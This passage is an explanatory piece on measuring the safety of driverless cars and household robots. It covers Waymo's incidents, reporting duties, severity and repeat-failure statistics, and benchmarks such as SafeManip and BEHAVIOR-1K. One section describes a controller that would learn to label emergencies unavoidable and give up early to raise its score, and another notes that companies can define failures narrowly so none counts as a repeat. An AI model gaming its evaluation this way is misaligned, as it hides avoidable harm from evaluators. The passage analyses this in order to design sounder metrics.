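The narrow fix alone is better than the redesign alone for just over two years, after which the redesign is better. Doing both is much better than either alone. However, a narrow fix reduces the pressure to continue. Once the violations become less frequent and the recall is closed, a company may move its engineers to other work before they find the remaining causes.

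A temporary limit on operation can make a system safer until it is fixed, but the limit itself can be inadequate. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed for standing water on faster roads and then drove into it. While it developed a full fix, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, completing these changes on every affected car by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA (2026). In May, it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. A limit based on weather forecasts and maps works only if they identify the flooded places. Suspending service altogether is more expensive, but it is also more reliable because it does not depend on identifying those places.

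### Duties to report incidents

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems, under an order it first issued in 2021. The order can quickly alert the regulator to an incident. On 23 January 2026, Waymo reported that one of its cars had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation based on that report five days later, as recorded in its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

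Passing a school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash, so the order did not require Waymo to report it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) confirms that the school-bus investigation began with a media report. A duty to report only crashes misses dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone, when a remedy would do the most good.

Companies also have to file a recall when they determine that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. This duty covers behaviour that has not caused a crash, as the school-bus recall shows, but it depends on the company's own judgement. The filing also comes late. In the school-bus case, the public learned the technical explanation only after the remedy was complete.

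In 2025, US regulators loosened the crash-reporting rules for driver-assistance systems. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy defended the change on grounds of efficiency and competitiveness, while safety advocates said it weakened accountability, according to School Bus Fleet. States can set their own conditions for driverless cars. In April 2026, California approved regulations that strengthen safety requirements, oversight and enforcement, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

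Incident-reporting duties for AI systems outside vehicles are newer and mostly concern the largest models. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of models trained with the most computing power 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

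California's definition includes cases where loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury. An agent's deletion of a customer's database or double payment of a bill would not normally qualify. As with the school buses, a failure that happens to injure nobody can fall below the threshold even if the next one might injure someone.

### Shared databases

The classic argument for sharing incident reports between organisations comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

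The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs it and removes names from the reports. Pilots who report an unintentional violation also receive some protection from penalties. These features encourage people to report mistakes that did no damage and that nobody else noticed. Analysts can then warn airlines and airports about a hazard before it causes a crash. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed.

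The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, also aims to prevent repeated failures. Volunteers and editors collect incidents, mostly from news coverage. Developers can search it for failures in systems like their own and turn them into test cases. However, news stories rarely include the logs or software versions needed to find a cause. A developer might learn that robotaxis have passed school buses, but not that the cause was an older feature interacting with new predictions. There is little direct evidence that the database has made such failures less common.

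Independent local records were more clearly useful in the school-bus case. The district's videos gave NHTSA specific incidents to ask Waymo about, and the incident on 1 December, within two weeks of the rollout, showed that violations had not stopped. Waymo could monitor its own cars, but without the cameras on the buses, anyone else would have found it much harder to check its claims.

Austin also keeps a public dashboard of problems with driverless cars. The city had recorded 230 since 2023, including near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police directions, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Such a record can reveal problems that crash reports leave out, but records from different sources do not always agree. For 2024, the city recorded two collisions involving driverless cars, while the newspaper counted just under two dozen in Austin in NHTSA's data. Without common definitions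 and a way to match events across databases, investigators may count one failure twice or overlook a pattern spread across several databases.

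## Measuring reduced harm and prevented repetition

Judging whether a controller made a crash less severe requires comparing the crash with a hypothetical one in which a different controller faced the same situation. Software engineers can approximate this comparison by restoring the same starting state and rerunning a task, as UndoBench does. Investigators can't rerun a real crash, so they have to model what another driver would have done.

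### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video from the car and a school camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned onto a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

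According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has less than a fifth as much kinetic energy at 6 mph as at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the software's quick reaction greatly reduced the severity of the impact.

The model appears to be NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). Kusano et al. (2023) explain that Waymo fitted it to records of near-crashes in which human drivers were already looking at the hazard. Such a model has to predict how soon a driver responds after the hazard becomes visible and how hard they then brake or steer. Engineers put the modelled driver into a simulated copy of the encounter, at the real car's position and speed, and calculate the impact.

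If the car and the modelled human both brake at 7 m/s², starting to brake about 0.3 seconds earlier reduces the speed at which the girl is hit from 14 mph to 6 mph. NIEON is a demanding standard for reactions. Kusano et al. note that no real driver can match it, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

Waymo has also tested NIEON on reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. According to The Robot Report, NIEON prevented 62% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. This sample favours any replacement driver because it includes only encounters in which the original driver crashed, and leaves out those that a human handled safely but the software might not have.

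### Whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly

The comparison with NIEON begins when the girl becomes visible. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that this ignores what a careful driver would have done before then. Children often step out from between vehicles during school drop-off, so a competent driver would expect it and slow down. He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might have taken a different route, and pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

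Waymo's figures give a rough idea of how much the approach speed mattered. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. For the Waymo car, this was at least 17² − 6², or 253. If it had started braking at the same point from below 15.9 mph (√253), it would have stopped before reaching the girl. For the modelled human, the reduction was 17² − 14², or 93.

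| Driver | Approach speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car, as reported | 17 mph | under 6 mph |
| Waymo's model of an attentive human | 17 mph | about 14 mph |
| Waymo's car, slightly slower | 15 mph | no impact |
| Attentive human, slower | 12 mph | about 7 mph |
| Attentive human, much slower | 9 mph | no impact |

The last three rows are estimates based on rounded speeds. They probably understate the benefit of driving slowly, because a slower car also covers less ground before the brakes take effect. They also don't account for the girl being in a slightly different place when a slower car arrived. Still, a human with ordinary reactions who approached at about 11 mph would have hit her no harder than the Waymo car did. So whether the software did better than a careful driver depends on how fast a careful driver would have been going.

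The NTSB places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, so the car was well below the limit where it hit the girl. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier in the 15 mph zone. That is possible, but the car could also have reached 17 mph by accelerating gently, at about 0.7 m/s², after leaving that zone.

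NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school, including whether it obeyed the speed limits, and how it behaved after the impact. As of its March 2026 account, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

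Waymo's comparison and Koopman's objection can both be right. The software may have approached faster than a careful human would and then reacted faster than any human. An evaluation should therefore model at least two drivers, one that starts at the car's actual speed and one that chooses its own approach speed. The second is harder to model because near-crash records show how people react to a hazard, but not how often they avoid one by slowing down early.

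### Why average severity can mislead

With data from many crashes, evaluators can compare fleets instead of modelling each encounter. Average crash severity, an obvious measure, depends on which crashes a system avoids. Suppose four systems drive the same distance in the same conditions.

| System | Crashes of severity 1 | Crashes of severity 5 | Mean severity | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
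| A | 15 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| B: avoids the mild crashes | 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| C: softens the severe crashes | 20 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| D: adds 20 mild crashes | 35 | 5 | 1.5 | 60 |

Total harm over the same distance ranks the four systems correctly, but average severity per crash does not. System B is safer than system A, even though its average crash is two and a half times as severe. System D is the most harmful of the four but has the second-lowest average severity.

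Mild crashes make up a large share of real data. Waymo reports that 43% of its vehicle collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and that it cannot reliably estimate a comparable figure for human drivers. If these collisions cause almost no harm, leaving them out would raise the mean severity by about 75%, even though the crashes themselves would be the same. The US crash-reporting order began leaving out some mild crashes in June 2025. It originally covered any physical contact, but its thresholds are now closer to those for crashes that human drivers report to the police.

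Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by reporting a separate rate for each level of severity. Waymo does this in its safety data, which show 81% fewer crashes with any injury than its human benchmark, and 90% fewer with a serious injury or worse. These figures are Waymo's own and depend on how it chose the benchmark. But they show more than a mean could, because a fleet that avoided only mild crashes would show no reduction in serious ones.

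Separate rates still do not show whether the system prevented a severe crash or made it less severe, since either lowers the number of severe crashes. In simulation, evaluators can run two controllers on the same encounters and group them by whether both controllers crash, only one does, or neither does. The encounters where both crash show how well each controller reduces severity, without distortion from avoided crashes. The others show how well each avoids crashes. With real crashes, evaluators cannot identify the encounters where both would crash, because they cannot tell which of one fleet's crashes would also have happened to the other.

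### Testing whether a failure has stopped

To test a remedy, evaluators need to know how long a system must run without a repeat before the failure rate can be said to have fallen. Suppose the failure has probability p in each encounter, and encounters are independent. The probability of n encounters in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a value of p makes this probability less than 5%, a clean record rules out that value with 95% confidence. The limit is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

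p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 encounters without a repeat, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If the old rate was 1 in 1,000, this shows that it has fallen, but not by how much. Showing a tenfold reduction takes 30,000 encounters without a repeat.

A good remedy can fail this test by chance:

| True rate after the remedy | Chance of 3,000 clean encounters | Chance of 30,000 clean encounters |
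|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (no change) | 5% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 74% |

Even if a remedy halves the failure rate, at least one repeat will usually occur within 3,000 encounters, so a single repeat does not prove that the remedy failed. With n encounters, one repeat raises the 95% upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. One repeat in 4,700 encounters is therefore as good evidence that the rate has fallen as no repeats in 3,000.

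The old rate is also uncertain. If it is based on 12 incidents, the true rate could plausibly be about half the estimate, so a cautious evaluator would require nearly twice as many encounters without an incident. Before Waymo's school-bus remedy, police issued about one related citation per 1.2 million miles. The simple test would therefore require 3.6 million miles without a citation, assuming as many buses and as much enforcement as before.

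The new encounters have to be as difficult as the old ones. If half of the 3,000 involve a parked bus with its lights off, only 1,500 test the remedy, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 1 in 500. That is above the old rate, so a record with no failures no longer shows that the rate has fallen. Repeated trips past the same bus stop also add less evidence than the same number of trips past different stops, because the encounters are not independent. If a software update changes the relevant behaviour, earlier encounters may no longer count.

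If people always report the same share of failures, the reported rate falls in proportion to the true rate, and the test still works. The test becomes unreliable when that share changes. If the share halves after a remedy that does nothing, the chance of 3,000 encounters without a report rises from 5% to 22%. If publicity doubles the share, a remedy that halves the true rate will appear to have had no effect.

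Whether a failure counts as a repeat depends on whether repeats are defined by outcome or by cause. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, the Santa Monica crash was the second time a Waymo car made contact with a child. The two incidents had the same kind of outcome but may have had different causes.

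Whether a remedy appears to work can depend on whether a repeat failure is defined by its cause or its outcome. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, a software fault causes 70% of cases, and a remedy removes this fault completely. Over the next 3,000 encounters, the fault will cause no failures, but there is a 59% chance of at least one from another cause. A company could also define each failure so narrowly that none ever counts as a repeat. Evaluators should therefore choose the definition before they see the new data and report results by both outcome and cause.

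### Failures per opportunity

Safety measures for robots that handle objects also need to count encounters. A robot that stops moving at the start of a task never drops anything, so counting drops per task makes it look safe. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of violations by the number of opportunities to commit one.

SafeManip is a benchmark for simulated robots doing household tasks. Each of its safety rules has a trigger and a requirement. For example, a robot that picks up an object must hold it steadily until release, and a robot that touches raw food must be sanitised before touching clean objects. The rules are written in a formal logic for sequences of events, and a program converts each rule into a monitor that checks the simulation at every time step.

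An ordinary monitor would stop being useful after the first violation, because the rule stays broken for the rest of the run. Huang and colleagues add a recovery condition to each monitor. When the robot meets it, for instance by regaining a steady grip, the monitor resets and can count further violations. For each rule, the benchmark then gives

- violations per triggered event: V / N
- unsafe time per triggered event: U / N

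where N is the number of triggered events, V the number of violations and U the number of time steps spent in violation.

Suppose one robot picks up an object in each of 100 runs and drops five. Another picks up an object in only 10 of 100 runs and drops two. The second robot has fewer drops per run, but it drops 20% of the objects it picks up, compared with 5% for the first. If a robot never picks anything up, its drop rate is undefined, so evaluators should record it as untested instead of safe. Ten pickups in a row without a drop show only that the drop rate is probably below about 26%.

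Huang and colleagues tested seven robot controllers on tasks from two simulators, with 50 runs per task. In the simpler simulator, LIBERO, controllers that completed more tasks also had fewer violations per opportunity. In RoboCasa365, which has longer and more varied tasks, controllers that completed more tasks seemed to have more violations per opportunity. This second result is weak evidence because it comes from only five controllers and was not statistically significant.

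There is stronger evidence that a robot can complete a task without doing it safely. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, but successful runs still contained violations. In tasks that involved plating and serving food, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with 0.06 for all runs. Some robots completed these tasks by making unsafe contact, and a success rate does not distinguish those runs from safe ones.

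The hygiene rule's rate ranged from 1.15 to 1.96 violations per triggered event. It is not a probability, because breaking the rule once can lead to several forbidden contacts. Unsafe time per event measures duration instead. Most violations last only a moment, but contamination continues until the robot is clean.

Dividing by opportunities has a drawback of its own: it gives no credit to a system that sensibly avoids the hazard. A car that takes a different route at school drop-off time meets fewer children, but its rate of collisions per encounter may stay the same. Evaluators can account for this by measuring each part of

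harm per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter × harm per failure.

Avoiding the school lowers encounters per mile, slowing down lowers failures per encounter, and braking in an unavoidable crash lowers harm per failure. The same formula works for a household robot, with tasks in place of miles.

### Consequences instead of contacts

SafeManip counts a violation the same way whether the robot nudges a bowl or smashes it. Measuring harm per failure requires checking what happened to the object. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* that counting every unwanted contact overstates the danger. A robot may have to touch the table to pick up a cup, or move one object to reach another.

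BEHAVIOR-1K is a benchmark of simulated household chores. Its usual measure, the Q-score, is the share of a task's goals that are met at the end, however the robot achieved them. In one example, a robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close it. The robot puts all three away but drops the mixer on the way and leaves the cabinet open. It scores 3/4 because the cabinet is open, and dropping the mixer doesn't affect the score.

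Rasouli and colleagues propose a safety score, sQ, that gives no credit for a goal if the robot dropped or mishandled a critical object, or if an object that should stand upright ended up tilted by more than 30 degrees. Under sQ, the robot with the mixer scores 2/4. A further version, seQ, adds goals for objects the robot uses but is not asked to move, such as a chopping board. The robot loses credit if such an object falls or moves more than 10 cm. In a lunchbox task with six ordinary goals and two extra ones, a robot that meets four ordinary goals and keeps the box in place but drops the board scores (4 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 0.625.

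They tested the two top entries from a 2025 competition on 20 tasks.

| Average over 20 tasks | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Q-score | 0.256 | 0.192 |
| sQ | 0.239 | 0.173 |
| seQ | 0.356 | 0.304 |

sQ is only slightly lower than Q, partly because the robots often failed before they had much chance to break anything. A robot that drops a plate and never finishes the goal also scores zero on both measures, so sQ does not penalize it for the plate. Rasouli and colleagues therefore also report the number of violations.

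The seQ scores are higher than the Q-scores because leaving an object alone earns credit. In the cabbage-cooking task, the winner met none of the goals and averaged 1.5 violations involving supporting objects per run, but scored 0.389. The paper's figures imply that a robot that never moved would have scored 0.556. A safety score that gives credit for inaction needs either a stationary robot as a baseline or a separate score for completing the task.

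These scores also record damage only as present or absent. Dropping a toaster and dropping a plate each lower the score by one goal, and a hazard to a person would need a different scale. The 10 cm and 30 degree limits are practical proxies for damage, as delta-v is for injury.

### Generating crashes of a chosen type

Severe crashes are too rare to provide enough test cases, so researchers generate them in simulation. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CCFM*, describe a program that makes another vehicle collide with the car under test in a chosen way. It works in three steps:

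1. A selector chooses a nearby vehicle and one of four crash types: rear-end, side, cut-in or head-on. It favours vehicles that are close, well placed for that type of crash and able to cause it without leaving the road layout.
2. The program sets targets for the point of contact, the angle between the vehicles and the severity.
3. A generative model trained on recorded traffic turns random numbers into a sequence of steering and speed commands. At each stage, the program adjusts the sequence towards the targets, which keeps the driving fairly realistic.

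In simulations based on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, the program produced a collision in 46.4% of scenes, compared with 25.8% for the best earlier method tested. The crash was of the chosen type 84.3% of the time. The program cannot guarantee a collision, because the car under test keeps reacting. With a planner better at evasive manoeuvres, the collision rate fell to 36.1%.

Control over severity is less well established. Adding the severity target to the other two raised the mean relative speed at impact only from 2.6 to 2.8 m/s, or about 10 km/h, so many of the crashes were mild. The main results give the average and spread of impact speeds but not how closely each crash matched its intended severity, which testers of protective controllers would need to know.

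Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their evaluation does not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. Without this distinction, a test cannot show whether a controller should have prevented a crash or made it less severe. The escape-route search used by Yan and colleagues could sort the generated crashes into these two groups.

Two controllers are also hard to compare because the attacking vehicle replans twice a second in response to the car under test, so each controller faces a different attack. Evaluators could record one attack and replay it for both, but then the attacking vehicle would no longer respond to the car. Running both kinds of test would show whether the results depend on which kind is used.

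Generated crashes also occur in different proportions from real ones. Suppose a controller reduces harm by 80% in head-on crashes but increases it by 10% in rear-end crashes, and both types would otherwise cause equal harm per crash. The controller reduces total harm by 35% in a test with equal numbers of each, but increases it by 1% if 90% of real crashes are rear-end and 10% are head-on. Test results need weighting by how often each type of crash happens on the road.

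### Simulators and weak baselines

A result from one simulator may not hold in another, or even when the test is repeated in the same one. When Rasouli and colleagues reran the winning competition entry with its published settings, its scores on three tasks differed from the posted results by more than 27%. They suspect that small random differences in lighting, shadows and the appearance of objects were the cause. Score differences this large could easily change the ranking of two similar systems, so evaluators should repeat each test and publish the spread of scores.

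Safety results from simulation may not carry over to hardware. SafeFall's advantage over damped joints was much smaller on the real robot, but the simulation measured peak force and the hardware test measured impulse, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from simulator errors. Measuring the same quantity in both tests would answer that. SafeManip has a related limitation because its monitors use the exact positions and contacts that a simulator provides. A real robot would have to estimate these from its sensors, and some apparent violations would be sensor errors.

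A weak baseline, such as a falling robot that keeps trying to walk or a car that steers at random, can make a protective controller look better than it is. The most useful baseline is usually the simplest sensible response, such as braking fully in a car, damping the joints of a robot, or having an agent check the account before it retries a payment. If a complicated controller barely improves on this, its extra risk of faults may not be worthwhile. Evaluators should also compare the new system with the previous version, since that is what it will replace.

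### Who decides that a failure was unavoidable

An evaluation that doesn't count unavoidable failures gives developers a reason to classify failures as unavoidable. Suppose two controllers face the same 100 emergencies, 60 of which are avoidable. Each controller's score is the share of failures it prevents among the emergencies it did not declare unavoidable.

| | Controller X | Controller Y |
|---|---|---|
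| Emergencies declared unavoidable | 40 | 60 |
| Emergencies it tries to prevent | 60 | 40 |
| Failures prevented | 50 | 38 |
| Score | 83% | 95% |
| Total failures | 50 | 62 |

Controller Y has the better score because it gave up on 20 emergencies that it could have tried to prevent. A controller trained to maximise this score would learn to give up early.

An independent test, such as the one by Yan and colleagues, can remove the incentive. Evaluators can then score each system's alarms on precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and on recall, the share of unavoidable emergencies that the system recognised. If both controllers recognise all 40 unavoidable emergencies, each has a recall of 100%, but controller Y's precision is 67% because 20 of its 60 alarms were false. Yan and colleagues note that recall matters more when a measure is used to protect a car in operation, and precision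 matters more when regulators use it to judge a car's safety.

The log alone cannot always show whether a protective controller was needed. If a humanoid robot wrongly predicts a fall and drops to the floor, the log will record a fall, and the prediction will look correct. Evaluators have to use a simulator to restore the robot's state just before the protective controller took over, and let the nominal controller continue. If the robot regains its balance, the protective controller caused the fall. Repeating the test with small changes to the starting state would show how often this happens.

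Companies can make a similar error when they describe crashes. Six days before the Santa Monica collision, a robotaxi from Zoox, another driverless-car company, hit a parked vehicle's door as the driver opened it. Zoox said the contact was unavoidable. Koopman responds that a careful driver might have expected the door to open, especially if the vehicle had just parked, and slowed down or moved over. Both statements may be true, because a crash that is unavoidable once the door opens may have been easy to avoid five seconds earlier. Evaluators should state the moment from which they judge avoidability and test at least one earlier moment.

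### Measures to report together

No single number can show whether a system avoids failures, softens the rest and stops repeating them. The following measures cover these tasks separately.

| Measure | What evaluators should publish |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles or tasks, and the number of encounters with each hazard |
| Task performance | The share of tasks completed, with a stationary system as a baseline |
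| Failures | Failures per encounter, divided by an independent test into avoidable and unavoidable |
| Severity | The rate at each level of severity and total harm, with harm to people outside the system listed separately |
| Reduction in harm | Results on the same encounters for the system, its previous version, a simple protective response and a careful driver |
| Handover | Precision and recall, the warning time, and the harm from needless protective manoeuvres |
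| Aftermath | Harm added after the first impact or error, and the time taken to reach a stable state |
| Repetition | Encounters and repeats since the remedy, by outcome and by cause, with the upper limit on the rate |
| Evidence | Which results come from simulation, and how closely physical tests of the same quantities agree |

Completing the row on reduction in harm for the Santa Monica crash would require the car's speed in the seconds before the crash, the distance at which the girl became visible, and the response time assumed for the human driver. Outside researchers could then repeat Waymo's calculation at 17 mph and test whether the result changes at 15 or 10 mph.
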